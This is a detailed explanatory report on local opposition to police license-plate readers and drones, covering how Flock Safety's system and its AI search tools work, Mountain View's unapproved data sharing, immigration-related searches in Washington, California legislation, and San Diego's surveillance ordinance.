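# Community opposition to police license-plate readers and drones

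## How plate readers and police drones work and who approves them

An automated license plate reader (ALPR), or plate reader, is a camera with software that reads the plate of every passing vehicle and stores each reading with a time, a place and an image. Police send a "drone as first responder" to an emergency call to stream video before officers arrive. Thousands of American police agencies use plate readers, and more than a thousand police, fire and emergency agencies now hold the federal permission they need to run such a drone programme. Since 2025 residents have pressed city councils to cancel, refuse or restrict both. The campaign has moved fastest against plate readers. Between January and mid-August 2026 more than 50 agencies or local governments cancelled, suspended or rejected a contract or switched their cameras off, according to a count from the protest group DeFlock cited in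 *Flock Safety says it will totally be better* (Rankin and Lauer, 2026).

Plate readers are older than police drones. The U.S. Border Patrol began using them in the late 1990s and police departments followed in the 2000s, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Law Enforcement and Technology* (2024), a briefing for members of Congress. Departments first wanted them to find stolen cars. By 2020, every police department serving more than a million residents had plate readers, but only about 22 percent of all departments did. The equipment was getting cheaper by then. A new dedicated reader cost an estimated $15,000 to $20,000, while software that reads plates through an existing camera could cost as little as $50 per camera.

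### One car past a plate reader

A license-plate reader on a roadside pole photographs passing vehicles, including those nobody is looking for. *Automated License Plate Recognition*, from the International Association of Chiefs of Police (IACP), describes the usual hardware as either a fast camera with an infrared filter or a high-resolution camera next to an infrared one. Infrared makes reflective plates stand out at night.

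Software then converts the picture of the plate into text, a step called optical character recognition. Cameras from Flock Safety, the Atlanta company that dominates the market, send their images to remote servers for this step. Flock's chief executive, Garrett Langley (2026), explained in *Flock Updates Privacy, Accountability, Security, and Transparency Safeguards* that the company trains its recognition models on plate designs from all 50 states, retrains them weekly and gives every reading a confidence score.

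Next the system compares the text with hot lists, lists of plates that police are looking for. The most important one comes from the FBI's National Crime Information Center, which holds records of stolen plates, stolen vehicles and vehicles used in felonies, along with plate numbers from its files on individuals. The FBI sends police agencies an updated extract twice a day. Flock's customers can also draw on the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children and more than 19 state databases, according to Flock Safety's *National LPR Network*. Departments also write their own lists.

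Agencies can leave out parts of the FBI's list. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, asked police agencies for their settings and found that some had alerts on for the FBI's category of immigration violators while others had them off. This setting can determine whether a town's cameras help immigration enforcement, and the council that approved the cameras may never have discussed it.

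If a plate matches, police receive an alert. Langley writes that before sending one, Flock's software checks the issuing state as well as the characters and drops low-confidence readings. The Congressional Research Service notes that an alert alone does not give an officer grounds for an arrest, and that the officer must confirm the record is accurate and up to date. Flock also expects the officer to look at the plate, since a misreading can otherwise lead police to stop the wrong driver.

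Flock keeps a record of a vehicle even when it matches nothing police are looking for. Flock Safety's *License Plate Reader Policy* (2025) lists the contents of that record as images of the plate and vehicle, the plate number and state, features such as colour and make, and the date, time and camera location. By default, the system deleted records after 30 days until 13 August 2026, when Flock's chief executive, Garrett Langley, cut the period to seven. Existing customers keep their current period unless they choose to adopt the shorter one. Detectives on the shorter setting can move particular records into separate storage for an active case. Langley defends the seven-day default with an internal analysis in which more than 90 percent of searches without a full plate took place within a week. That figure excludes searches for a complete plate, which let an officer follow a particular person's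 car.

During the retention period, an officer can type in a vehicle's plate and see where and when cameras recorded it. If the department has opted to share its data, officers elsewhere can do the same. These network searches may cover cameras statewide or nationwide, and they became the central dispute in Mountain View, California. The software records each search in an audit log, with the user's name, the date and time, the plate and the stated purpose. Flock's system does not require a judge's approval at any point.

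The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Legislation and Oversight of Law Enforcement Use* (2026) observes that critics object much more to the storage and searching of records than to the alerts. This makes sense because the stored records concern everyone who drives, not just the drivers on a hot list.

### What AI adds

Character recognition still needs a legible plate. Flock's newer features let police search without one.

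The oldest of them is the vehicle fingerprint, Flock's name for recognising a car by its visible features (the company now also says "Vehicle Signature"). Flock's post *Vehicle Recognition Software for Investigation-grade LPR* (Lieberman, 2026) lists make, body type, colour, decals, bumper stickers, racks, toolboxes and temporary or missing plates. An officer who has only a witness's description can enter "Blue Ford F-150 with trailer", the example on Flock Safety's product page *Flock LPR*, and the results will include the pickup photographed from the roadside pole. The feature also helps when a thief has swapped or covered the plate. With this feature, removing the plate from a stored record would not make the car anonymous.

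The same data can link cars to each other. *Flock Cameras Can Surveil Cars Without License Plates* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a 2024 company presentation that offered police a way to locate several vehicles that seem to be travelling together. Schneier, a security technologist, adds that this kind of analysis predates AI.

In August 2025 Flock announced a tool for investigating crimes using ordinary language, which brings up a few dozen relevant images in seconds, according to Bloomberg Law's *Controversial Surveillance Startup Flock Adds AI to Police Tech* (2025). Flock's FreeForm feature works on the same principle, using image recognition to find footage that matches an officer's description of a car, a person or something else. 404 Media's *How Cops Use Flock to Track People, Not Cars* found at least hundreds of searches for people, including "person on skateboard" and "heavy-set male with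 a black and white hat". Some searches mentioned race or signs of a person's politics. Only some of Flock's cameras support these searches, which usually cover a smaller area than plate searches, though some ran across many hundreds of cameras.

According to BGR's *Flock Cameras Are Tracking More Than License Plates*, Flock says its plate readers do not recognise faces or identify people. On its product page, the company also rules out adding facial recognition. Even if this is true, the objection remains, because police can search hundreds of cameras for a man in a particular hat and learn where he went without his face or his name.

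Flock has also developed tools that search by behaviour. In July 2025, American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) analyst Jay Stanley (2025) criticised the company in *Surveillance Company Flock Now Using AI to Report Us to Police* for offering to flag "suspicious" movement patterns to police. A year later, WIRED reporters used files exposed by Flock's login pages to reconstruct a more ambitious product, OS Investigate (earlier called Nightshift). The Next Web's *Flock built an AI tool that lets police search for people* summarises their findings. An officer enters a place, a period and a behaviour, and the tool returns vehicles or people that fit. One ready-made prompt finds the vehicles that cameras saw most often in a neighbourhood over the past 14 days, on the theory that their drivers are likely witnesses. Another finds any car that stopped at three or more shops within three days. WIRED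 counted 19 prompts that concern patterns and 14 that work without a plate, a name or a physical description.

The tool can then link a plate to names, addresses, relatives, phone numbers and online accounts, because it can draw on police case files, arrest records, emergency-call logs and commercial identity databases as well as camera data. One prompt is a request to map the homes of everyone arrested more than twice in two years and produce a detailed "workup" on three of them.

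The reconstruction can't fully establish how the tool works. TechRadar's *Flock's AI search tool for police officers has been reverse engineered* reports that the exposed code did not include the model's underlying instructions or the checks on Flock's servers, and that the interface warns of possible mistakes. Flock told WIRED that a small group of police partners was testing OS Investigate, that it is separate from the plate-reader product and that its features may change. The company did not dispute the features WIRED described.

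Chad Marlow, an ACLU attorney, worries that an officer who asks the software to find criminal patterns will get a different answer from one who asks whether there are any. In August 2026 Flock promised that by the end of the year it would require a case code, a number tying each search to a specific investigation. But a search for suspicious shoppers comes before any investigation it might lead to. Deleting data quickly looks like the firmer limit here, since a search of the past 14 days would cover only the last seven in a city that deletes its data after a week.

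### One emergency call answered by a drone

Suppose someone calls 911 about a man trying car doors in a parking lot. In a department with a drone programme, the address goes to both patrol officers and a drone operator at a desk. The operator launches a drone from a dock, a fixed station where it recharges, often on the roof of a public building. Software then flies the drone to the call. A retired officer who built the programme in Campbell, California, says in the Federal Aviation Administration article *Drone Debrief* that the dock opens and the drone takes off and follows a pre-programmed route.

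At the scene, the operator points the camera, which may have a powerful zoom and an infrared sensor that detects body heat. The video streams to the station, and officers on their way can watch it on a tablet. Brandon Karr, who started the programme in Pearland, Texas, says its drones resolve about a quarter of their calls alone and reach the scene three to six minutes before officers. Karr is an enthusiast for police drones and does not explain how he arrived at these figures.

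EFF notes that police can store, share and analyse drone video like any other footage, including any images of backyards, roofs and windows. Turning the video into plate readings takes very little extra software. Flock advertises that its drones can read a plate from as far as 2,000 feet away, so a flight to a parking lot can add to the same kind of records as a pole-mounted camera.

The model of sending drones to emergency calls comes from Chula Vista, a California city between San Diego and the Mexican border, where police began doing so in 2018. Early programmes were justified as a response to dangerous situations, such as car crashes and armed suspects. But an analysis by the magazine Government Technology, which EFF cites, found that many of Chula Vista's flights went to low-risk calls about homeless people, mental health or loud music. These flights can be seen as a gentler alternative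 to a patrol car, but opponents stress that they can also be seen as aerial surveillance of people who have done little or nothing wrong.

### The federal waiver

For several years, federal aviation rules held back police use of drones flown from a desk. Drone pilots must normally keep the aircraft in sight so that it doesn't hit a plane or helicopter. An officer at a desk cannot see a drone across town, so the department needs a beyond-line-of-sight waiver, which is the FAA's permission to fly a drone that its operator cannot see directly.

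Before 2025, FAA drone waivers commonly required a rooftop observer to watch the sky, which limited how far the drone could fly and required paying another person. At the end of 2024, police in Fort Wayne, Indiana, received a waiver to fly without the observer, which Government Technology's *FAA Flexible Drone Waivers Offer Boost for First Responders* called first-of-its-kind.

The FAA made something similar generally available in the spring of 2025, when it replaced its older authorisation with a simpler Certificate of Waiver that let agencies use technology in place of a human observer. Charles Werner, a retired fire chief who heads the drone association DRONERESPONDERS, told McNabb (2025), *Major Breakthrough in Drone as First Responder (DFR) Waivers*, that this was the most significant change since 2016. Police1, a news site for police officers, attributes the change to safety data that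 showed little risk of collision with small aircraft, and to new requirements such as parachutes, anti-collision lights and detection equipment.

By 11 June 2025, the FAA had received 300 applications and approved 214. According to EFF, which obtained the list through a public-records request, more than 1,000 public safety agencies had a waiver under the new process by February 2026, compared with 976 waivers from 2018 to April 2025. The rate rose from about a dozen a month to about a hundred.

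The number of programmes has certainly grown too, but it is hard to say by how much, because a waiver permits flights without obliging anyone to buy a drone, and the list also includes fire departments and other emergency services. DroneXL (2026), a trade news site, describes the agencies on it as "a short step" from a programme, so it seems fair to treat the list as a count of places that could soon have to decide whether to start one.

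The FAA has also since loosened its limit on how many drones one pilot can fly. In March 2026 the drone maker Skydio announced that 12 agencies, including the New York and San Francisco police, had permission for one pilot to fly up to four of its drones at once, DroneXL reported. A police department with this permission can pay one pilot to fly up to four drones.

### The companies and the scale

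Three founders started Flock in 2017. It leases cameras to police and to businesses, neighbourhood associations, schools and houses of worship, which can share their data with police. The company says it has contracts with more than 6,000 municipalities and more than 120,000 active cameras in 49 states, according to the Washington Examiner's *Flock CEO outlines policy changes after uproar over ‘surveillance’ network*. By the end of August 2026, volunteers who map the cameras had found over 137,000 plate readers of all brands, more than 80 percent of them Flock's, so the company's camera count is plausible.

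Flock also says that its network processes more than 20 billion vehicle scans a month. That averages about 70 scans a month for each of the roughly 280 million vehicles registered in the United States, though a commuter in a town with cameras at every entrance will be scanned far more often and a rural driver may not be scanned at all.

Flock's main competitors in plate reading are Axon, which makes the Taser and police body cameras, and Motorola Solutions, a long-standing supplier of police radios. The drone market is more open. Skydio supplies many of the largest departments, BRINC in Seattle builds drones specifically for emergency services, and both Flock and Axon sell their own drone programmes. The companies increasingly sell cameras, drones, gunshot detectors and software as a package that feeds a common searchable system, which makes a department that has bought one part a prospective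 customer for the rest.

Flock's business may be shifting from plate readers toward drones. In December 2026 the company cut 391 jobs, about 28 percent of its staff, after growing more slowly than it had expected, and called the past year its most challenging. In the same announcement it said that drones were its fastest-growing product line and that its drone business, Aerodome, would become a separate brand, according to ABC News' *Flock Safety cuts 28% of workforce, vows new safeguards* (2026).

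### Who approves them

The FAA reviews police drones for air safety and does not decide whether a city should have them. The Congressional Research Service reported in September 2026 that no federal law deals specifically with police use of plate readers. Members of Congress have introduced bills that would, among other things, bar federal money for the cameras or require federal agents to get a warrant before using the data.

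State laws vary widely. California's AB 481 is among the more demanding for drones. Before acquiring one, police must give notice and adopt a policy, which gives the public a chance to object before anyone signs a contract. They must also report on its use every year. In much of the country, the city or county decides with little state guidance.

In an ordinary purchase, the police chief chooses the product, the mayor or city manager signs the contract, and the council votes if the price exceeds the city's limit for purchases by staff. Some cities have passed a surveillance ordinance, a local law that requires public review and council approval before police acquire or use surveillance technology, whatever the price.

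Plate readers often cost little. Raleigh, the capital of North Carolina, pays about $75,000 a year for its Flock cameras, according to the city's *How Does Raleigh Use Flock Cameras?* A town that wants a handful of cameras will pay much less, and in many places a police chief or town manager can approve that amount alone.

The equipment can cost a city nothing. The Appeal's *First Came the Flock Cameras. Now Local Cops Want Autonomous Drones* describes vendors who offer police free trials and help them apply for grants and waivers, and police foundations and wealthy donors who pay for equipment directly. One Trump administration programme also offers $300 million to cities that invest in "proactive policing" and surveillance technology. A council may still have to vote to accept a grant, but voting no then means turning down money.

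Free trials and extensions can let cities use police technology without council approval. Nashville police quietly began a free trial of automated drones without a council vote or hearing. Council members started to consider restrictions once they found out, and after a public outcry the department announced on 6 August 2026 that it would end the trial. In Denver, the council voted to end the city's relationship with Flock, but the mayor negotiated a free extension that did not need the council's approval.

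By the time a contract reaches the council after a trial, officers have used the tool and can point to cases, so rejecting the contract means taking the tool away from them. A defender of trials could say that they let a city find out whether a tool works before it spends anything, and that councils do not vote on every radio and laptop either.

Even after a council approves a purchase, the vendor can change what the product does. Flock advertises that it updates its cameras continuously at no additional cost. EFF says the company turned its drones into flying plate readers in 2025 without much notice. A council that approved cameras years ago to catch car thieves may find that its police can now search for people by their clothing, without a new purchase that would put the matter back on its agenda.

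## Mountain View and the sharing of plate data with outside agencies

Mountain View, a city in Silicon Valley, introduced its license-plate readers openly. Police took the plan to an advisory board in April 2024, the city council voted on it in May, and the department wrote a policy on who could search the data. However, for most of the next year and a half, police agencies that the city had never approved could search the data.

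### The pilot and the approval rule

The contract covered a pilot of 24 Flock cameras on the main roads into and out of the city, which the council expected to review after a year. Data sharing worried people from the start. The Mountain View Voice, a local newspaper, reported that advisory board member Kavita Aiyar objected to giving the data "to everyone" and wanted outside agencies to have access only for specific queries, not permanently. Police Chief Mike Canfield and a captain assured the board that the data would not be used for immigration enforcement or out-of-state abortion investigations.

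The Mountain View Police Department's *Automated License Plate Readers (ALPRs)* (2024), the policy that followed in July, required outside agencies to request data in writing, naming the requester and the purpose. A captain or a deputy had to approve each request and keep it on file. The policy also banned sharing for immigration enforcement. In practice, the department gave approved agencies standing access, which Aiyar had argued against. About 75 California agencies had it by the end of 2025, and the department's *Transparency Portal* (2025), a public web page about the cameras, listed them.

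### How a network search works

Flock treats each customer's cameras and their records as a separate network, and the customer's settings determine who else can search it. According to the University of Washington Center for Human Rights' *Leaving the Door Wide Open* (2025), an agency can keep its data to itself, share it with particular agencies, or open its network to every participating police department within a certain distance, in the same state, or across the country.

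If a detective in Fresno is looking for a pickup, and both her department and Mountain View have turned on statewide search, she can enter a plate or a description, a time period and a reason. The software searches every network open to her at once and returns the matching photographs with their times and places. She doesn't need to know that Mountain View has cameras, and nobody there has to approve her search. The nationwide version, National Lookup, accepts only complete plate numbers, according to Flock Safety.

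When an officer from another agency searches Mountain View's plate data, the search appears in two audit logs. The officer's department can see it in a report on its own officers' searches, and Mountain View can see it in a report on searches by outsiders, which Flock calls a Network Audit. Neither report shows whether the search found anything.

Police departments have an incentive to leave these settings open. An agency that joins National Lookup can search every other member's cameras in return, according to The Daily Herald's *Lynnwood becomes one of the 1st in the state to terminate Flock* (2026). Flock told Senator Ron Wyden of Oregon that 75 percent of its police customers had joined, according to the ACLU.

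### What the audit turned up

In July 2025 the Mountain View Voice asked the police for records of searches. Until then, the department had mostly audited its own officers, though it had also checked outside access at random intervals and noticed nothing wrong, according to the newspaper's *Mountain View police recommend terminating license plate camera contract* (2026). A deeper audit, which Canfield said the request had partly prompted, found two open settings.

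The National Lookup setting was on from 14 August 2024, when the first camera went live, until some time that November. During that period, several federal agencies searched data from that one camera. The City of Mountain View's *City statement on Flock Safety Automated License Plate Reader System* (2026) lists offices of the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives, two Air Force bases, a federal inspector general and the Lake Mead recreation area in Nevada. It lists no immigration agency, and the access ended before President Trump returned to office.

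The statewide setting stayed on much longer, from August 2024 until police turned it off on 5 January 2026. The city says 29 of 30 cameras were exposed, while the newspaper wrote that the setting covered all of them. The two accounts are consistent because the thirtieth camera went up on 16 January, after the setting was turned off.

In *Amid immigration crackdown, Mountain View discovers unauthorized access to license plate data* (2026), Mountain View Voice reporters used records released by police to count roughly 600,000 searches of the city's plate data by more than 250 unapproved California agencies from December 2024 through December 2025. The city's statement of 30 January confirms the unapproved access but gives no totals, so the figures rest on the newspaper's count. Other officials have since repeated them, including Berkeley's police oversight board, which listed them among its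 concerns about Flock (City of Berkeley, 2026).

The 600,000 outside searches work out to about 1,500 a day. By comparison, the city's portal showed 440 searches, evidently by Mountain View's own officers, for a whole month in late 2025. Most of the outside searches probably covered the city's cameras along with those of many other departments, as the Fresno detective's did, rather than targeting Mountain View. The figure doesn't measure how many drivers outside police found there. Police blacked out the reason for each search before releasing the records. Canfield said that nothing in an initial review "jumped off the page".

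The approval rule also had a weakness. One of the approved agencies was the police department of El Cajon, near San Diego, which would have had access even if the statewide setting had been off all along. El Cajon ran about 7,000 searches on Mountain View's system over the same 13 months. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, was suing El Cajon for allegedly sharing plate data with more than 100 agencies in other states. Mountain View removed El Cajon on 30 January 2026, after the newspaper asked about it.

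### Who controls the settings

Flock Safety generally responds to complaints about sharing by saying that its customers decide. The company wrote in its *Statement in Response to Recent Reports* (2025) that customers "own and control access to their data" and that it never shares data without their knowledge or permission. A spokeswoman said of Mountain View that the settings "are always under the control of the agency", according to the Palo Alto Daily Post's *Mountain View Council votes to get rid of license plate cameras* (2026).

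Flock has a point, because police acknowledged in their report to the council that an administrator could turn either lookup feature on or off with a "single click". Someone in the department could have checked the settings at any time. Mountain View was not unusual in leaving them unchecked. When the University of Washington researchers asked police in Sedro-Woolley, Washington, for their audit reports, the city replied that it had never run any.

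Besides providing a settings page, Flock promises that customers know what they are sharing, but Canfield told the council that no meeting, tutorial or training session had mentioned a statewide or nationwide lookup. Flock couldn't tell the police who had turned the settings on, because it kept no log of such changes when the cameras were installed. It also couldn't explain how National Lookup later became disabled. The evidence therefore doesn't fully support either the city's statement that Flock turned on the nationwide search or the company's assurance that the agency was in control.

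In March 2025, Flock disabled National Lookup for all its California customers. This was sensible because California prohibits such sharing. But it also means that Flock can change a customer's sharing from its end, which is hard to reconcile with its statement that each customer has "sole authority" over sharing, quoted in Michigan Public's *Why some cities are ditching their Flock license plate readers* (2026).

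Residents could not have discovered the problem from public information. On 7 December 2025, with statewide search still on, Mountain View's portal listed only the approved agencies as having access. The University of Washington researchers found a similar problem in internal records. A sharing report from police in Renton listed 91 other organisations whose data its officers could search, but the department's audit log recorded searches of as many as 6,511 networks. The researchers concluded that outsiders could not establish whose data a department could search or who could search its own, and they suspected that administrators might struggle too.

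### The shutdown and the vote

On 2 February 2026, three days after the newspaper's story appeared, the police chief turned off all 30 cameras. In *Message to the Community from Police Chief Mike Canfield*, Canfield (2026) wrote that he had lost confidence in the vendor, Flock, and acknowledged that its system did not work the way he had assured residents it did.

Canfield still credited plate readers with helping in 87 commercial burglaries, 65 car burglaries and 42 home burglaries, and with helping police identify or arrest 41 suspects. The figures don't show how many of those cases police would have solved without the cameras. The city had paid Flock $154,650.

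Canfield recommended ending the contract, and on 24 February the council unanimously agreed. Dozens of residents had urged it to do so. One of them, George Duque, had fled Colombia as a boy. With his two children in the audience, he spoke about immigration agents "coming after people like my family", San José Spotlight (2026) reported. Mayor Emily Ann Ramos also spoke of the fear of immigration enforcement. She said she had doubts in 2024 but worried about seeming a Luddite, and that she regretted not voicing them, according to KTVU's *2 Bay Area mayors disagree over ending Flock surveillance contracts*.

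The statewide setting had been off for seven weeks by then, so the council could have kept the cameras and watched the settings more closely. Council member Chris Clark raised a different compromise, which would remove the city's cameras but let detectives continue to search Flock's database. His colleagues disliked the idea of keeping a relationship with the company, and one pointed out that doing so could hurt the city's chances of a refund. The compromise would also have let Mountain View search data on other towns' drivers while shielding its own. Several members said they did not want plate readers from another vendor either.

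The same day, Santa Clara County's supervisors voted 3-2 for a policy that bars the county sheriff from buying plate readers from Flock, according to Local News Matters' *Mountain View ends Flock Safety license plate reader contract* (2026).

### How immigration officers reach local data

Ramos said that U.S. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) never looked into Mountain View's data. Residents' fears drew on events elsewhere, which the University of Washington study describes in the most detail. Its researchers requested records from 48 Washington police agencies that use Flock and reviewed what 35 of them released.

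The simplest way for an immigration officer to get plate data is to ask a local officer to search for it, which requires no Flock account and no agreement with the city that owns the cameras. On 23 May 2025, someone at the Yakima County Sheriff's Office ran two searches across 89 networks and gave "ICE" as the reason. The searches appeared in the logs of at least ten other agencies. Washington law restricts local police from helping with civil immigration enforcement, and the researchers judged that these searches almost certainly broke it. They could identify the case only because the officer entered "ICE", whereas many officers enter something like "investigation".

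A police department can also share its network directly with a federal agency, as it would with a neighboring town's police. At least eight Washington agencies did this with the Border Patrol at some point in 2025. Flock said that the Border Patrol's parent agency, U.S. Customs and Border Protection (CBP), had sent requests and many departments had accepted them.

Flock had made those requests possible by giving CBP and Homeland Security Investigations access to its system in undisclosed pilot programmes. The Border Patrol's searches appeared in the logs of at least ten Washington departments that had not explicitly authorised them. Police in Renton, Auburn and Lakewood said they learned of the searches from the university's researchers, according to Government Technology's *Feds Searched Security Systems at Washington Police Agencies*. 404 Media's *CBP Had Access to More than 80,000 Flock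 AI Cameras Nationwide* showed from police data that CBP regularly searched more than 80,000 cameras across the country. It remains unclear whether the pilot let CBP bypass the Washington departments' settings or the departments had National Lookup on without realising that it gave federal users access.

The Record reported that Flock halted the pilots in August 2025, after an audit found that CBP had used the system to search for drivers in Illinois in violation of state law. In *Ensuring Local Compliance*, Langley (2025) conceded that some of the company's public statements had been inaccurate and that it had not built separate permissions for federal users. Flock then put those users in a separate category and removed them from statewide and nationwide search. Sharing with federal agencies is now off by default. National parks, veterans' hospitals and military bases remain customers and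 can still arrange one-to-one sharing, according to Flock Safety's *Does Flock Share Data With ICE?* (2026).

These changes should prevent a repeat of the pilot, but they do much less to stop an officer from running a search as a favour. Flock has added filters that block immigration-related terms in states where the law forbids such searches, and it now requires officers to choose a type of offence from a menu. Susie O'Hara, a council member in Santa Cruz, California, pointed out that an officer can pick a more "palatable" option from the menu.

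### SB 34 and the attempt to strengthen it

California's SB 34 requires a police department to publish a policy for its plate readers and keep records of who uses them. It forbids police to share plate data with federal agencies or agencies in other states, but allows sharing among police within California. Mountain View's nationwide setting therefore violated state law, while its statewide setting, which accounts for all 600,000 searches, violated only the city's own stricter rule.

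Agencies still share plate data in ways SB 34 forbids. Adam Schwartz, a lawyer at EFF, said in ABC7's *Mountain View suspends license plate readers* that "sometimes, the wrong box gets checked." Some violations look less accidental. Journalists found that police across Southern California repeatedly gave data to immigration agencies, according to CalMatters' *California kills bill regulating Flock cameras even as public rage grows* (2026). More than 230 police and sheriff's departments in the state use plate readers. Since June 2024, the attorney general's office has contacted 18 agencies about possible or known violations and sued one city, El Cajon.

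Senator Sabrina Cervantes, a Democrat from Riverside, tried to tighten the rules with SB 1013. Her bill would have limited searches to finding criminal suspects and missing people, restricted sharing with national databases by default, and required privacy training and random audits of departments by the attorney general's office. It passed the state Senate. On 31 August 2026, the last day of the session, the Assembly's majority leader, Cecilia Aguilar-Curry, stopped it before a floor vote. Attempts to change the plate-reader rules have failed every year since 2022, including a 2025 bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed.

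Nearly 40 police agencies and unions opposed SB 1013. Cory Salzillo of the California State Sheriffs' Association said it would have made plate data less useful for solving crimes, finding missing people and clearing the innocent. Police especially objected to limits on older records, which they said had helped with cold cases. The sheriffs still opposed the bill after Cervantes replaced mandatory deletion with a warrant requirement for most searches of data more than 60 days old.

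The police argument is somewhat persuasive against the limits on older data, but weaker against the audits, which would not have kept detectives from any record. The audits are also the part of the bill that might have helped Mountain View. The restriction on national databases would have changed little there because Flock had already disabled National Lookup in California, and the bill's main provisions would not have stopped one California department from searching another's cameras.

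### Santa Cruz and Lynnwood

Santa Cruz's council voted 6-1 on 13 January 2026 to end its contract, six weeks before Mountain View made its decision. Santa Cruz had learned in 2025 that outside agencies had searched data from its eight cameras through the national network, and its audits later found other California police running searches that appeared to concern immigration. O'Hara said the killing of Renee Macklin Good by an ICE agent in Minneapolis on 7 January hardened her view.

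The police chief had told the council that Flock helped his officers make 26 arrests between June 2024 and September 2025. Santa Cruz Local (2026) reported that the one dissenter, Sonja Brunner, proposed keeping the cameras and sharing data only with neighbouring counties that had similar values, but nobody seconded her motion. The majority objected to Flock more than to plate readers and left open the possibility of using another vendor. Peter Gelblum of the local ACLU chapter disagreed, saying that another company's data would be open to the same misuse and that the only protection is not to collect the data.

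Lynnwood, a city north of Seattle, turned on 25 cameras in June 2025. The council had unanimously approved them that January, with a state grant against car theft paying most of the $171,000 cost. Police Chief Cole Langdon intended to share the data only with Washington agencies that had signed an agreement. He soon found that nationwide lookup was on, and he turned it off after nine days. By then, out-of-state agencies had made more than 100,000 searches. Langdon said Flock's representatives "were not sure how this was happening". The number of searches that reached 25 new cameras in nine days supports the view that such totals mostly reflect the size of the network.

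At least 16 of the 100,000 searches directly concerned immigration, counting only those for which officers stated that purpose. The University of Washington study made the searches public that October, and residents began pressing the council to cancel. Langdon paused the programme. He said he would be comfortable turning the cameras back on if the state legislature passed SB 6002, which would have been Washington's first law on plate readers. Mayor George Hurst asked the council to wait the three weeks left in the session. Council member Isabel Mata replied that public trust could not be "put on hold" while the city waited to see whether safeguards would work next time. On 23 February 2026, the night before Mountain View's vote, the council cancelled the contract 7-0.

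## San Diego and the misuse of plate searches by police officers

San Diego's surveillance ordinance requires the city council to reconsider police surveillance technology every year, whereas Mountain View and Lynnwood reconsidered their cameras after someone found a fault in them. In December 2025 the San Diego council voted 5-3 to keep its plate readers. Eleven months later it voted 7-0 to stop using them, four days after a news report that police investigating one of their own officers had also searched for the car of a domestic violence victim.

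### How the ordinance works

The ordinance grew out of a fight over an earlier set of cameras. In 2016 San Diego agreed to spend $30 million on streetlights with sensors, which its Sustainability Department promoted as a way to collect traffic and parking data. About 3,000 of the lights also had cameras. Police took more than a year to realise this and began using the footage to solve crimes in 2018. After a public outcry, the city switched the whole system off in 2020, according to PANA's *The Flock fight was not a one-off* (2026), a repost of a San Diego Union-Tribune article. PANA, which works with immigrants and refugees, belongs to the TRUST SD Coalition, which campaigned against both the old and new cameras.

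The coalition and council member Monica Montgomery Steppe wrote the Transparent and Responsible Use of Surveillance Technology (TRUST) Ordinance, which the council passed in August 2022. City of San Diego's *Ordinance Number O-21762* (2024) contains the amended text. A department that wants a new surveillance technology starts by writing two documents:

- The impact report explains how the technology works, where it would go, what it would cost and how it might affect civil rights. It must also cover the alternatives the department considered and the experience of other cities.
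- The use policy sets enforceable rules on who may search the data and for what purposes, how long the city keeps it and how the city will check for misuse.

The department then holds a public meeting for every council district where it would use the technology. In practice, police usually hold one central meeting and broadcast it to other sites, where an officer takes questions, according to Axios' *How San Diego gets surveillance tech approved* (2026).

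Next, the documents go to the Privacy Advisory Board, a volunteer panel of experts and residents. The board has 90 days to recommend approval, propose changes, object or take no position. The council must consider this advice but can reject it. To approve the technology, the council has to find that the benefits outweigh the costs, that the use will safeguard civil rights and liberties, and that no effective alternative would cost less and intrude less.

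Every February the department reports how it used each approved technology, who it shared data with, what residents complained about and what any audits found. The board advises whether the use should continue, change or stop, and the council can then keep, modify or rescind the use policy. The council used its power to rescind in November 2026.

The ordinance also lets people sue if the city collects or searches their data in material violation of the rules. They can seek at least $1,000 or $100 for each day of the violation, whichever is more, but the city first gets 30 days to correct the problem. Winners can recover at most $15,000 in legal fees, which probably makes it hard to find a lawyer willing to sue a large city.

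### How the council narrowed it

Council member Raul Campillo proposed the fee cap in a 2022 amendment that also exempted officers working on federal task forces, and the amendment passed 5-4, Voice of San Diego reported.

The city then struggled to apply the law to technology it already owned. Departments had one year to take these technologies through the review, and the mayor's staff counted more than 300 of them. In 2023 the council moved the deadline to September 2026, according to StateScoop. The San Diego Union-Tribune (2024) reported that by January 2024 only one system, the new network of streetlight cameras and plate readers, had completed the full review, which took eight months.

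Mayor Todd Gloria argued that the ordinance covered too much. His office pointed out that the city's list of surveillance technologies included Google Maps and email newsletter software. In January 2024 the council voted 6-2 to exempt a range of tools (KPBS, *San Diego exempts police databases, security cameras from surveillance transparency law*, 2024). Gloria's complaint about Google Maps was fair, but the exemptions also covered fixed security cameras that protect city property, as well as police databases such as ARJIS, a regional network that U.S. Customs and Border Protection can use.

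During the meeting Campillo added an exemption for software that police use to analyse data from technology the city has already approved or exempted. Sean Elo-Rivera, then the council president, objected to exempting software that "supercharges the technology" from review. In April 2026 Axios' *San Diego police quietly signed new Flock tech deal* (2026) revealed a police contract for Flock Nova, which combines plate data with other records about people. Police considered it exempt and had not taken it to the privacy board. According to Axios' *San Diego privacy board seeks more police tech oversight* (2026), the board's chair, Tim Blood, learned of the contract from the press and asked the mayor and city attorney for a formal role in deciding what needs review.

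### The board's advice and the 2025 vote

The plate readers themselves were never exempt. San Diego had mounted 500 cameras with Flock's plate-reading software on streetlights, under a contract with a company called Ubicquia that named Flock as a subcontractor. On 5 November 2025 the board advised the council to stop using the plate readers until police had made four changes, set out in San Diego Privacy Advisory Board's *PAB Review and Recommendation* (2025). The police had to:

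- get a written statement from Flock that it had followed the city's policy and that nobody else had seen the data beyond what police had already reported;
- have a qualified person review Flock's outside security audits, which apparently nobody in the city was reading;
- answer residents' complaints in the annual report; and
- write down which duties belonged to police and which to the city's IT department.

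These are modest conditions. A department that wanted to keep its cameras could have met them largely with paperwork.

The board also wanted Flock's assurance in writing because it believed the city had no practical way to check for access from outside the police department's own section of the system. Flock stores the data on Amazon's servers, and the board thought the audit logs available to San Diego probably covered only that section.

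Outside agencies had already searched San Diego's data nearly 13,000 times between December 2023 and January 2024, Tamrat reported in the newspaper Voice & Viewpoint. Gloria blamed a configuration error that had opened the database to agencies within California. The Dispute Index's *San Diego plate reader internal affairs searches and shutoff vote* (2026), a summary of press reports and official statements, lists the Border Patrol and ICE among the searchers. Police ended this access, and the city later began weekly audits.

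A week after the board gave its advice, the council's Public Safety Committee voted unanimously to disregard it. Hundreds of people spoke when the full council considered the question on 9 December, most of them against the plate readers. Police Chief Scott Wahl called the outside access "an honest miss", according to KPBS's *San Diego City Council allows use of license plate reader technology* (2025).

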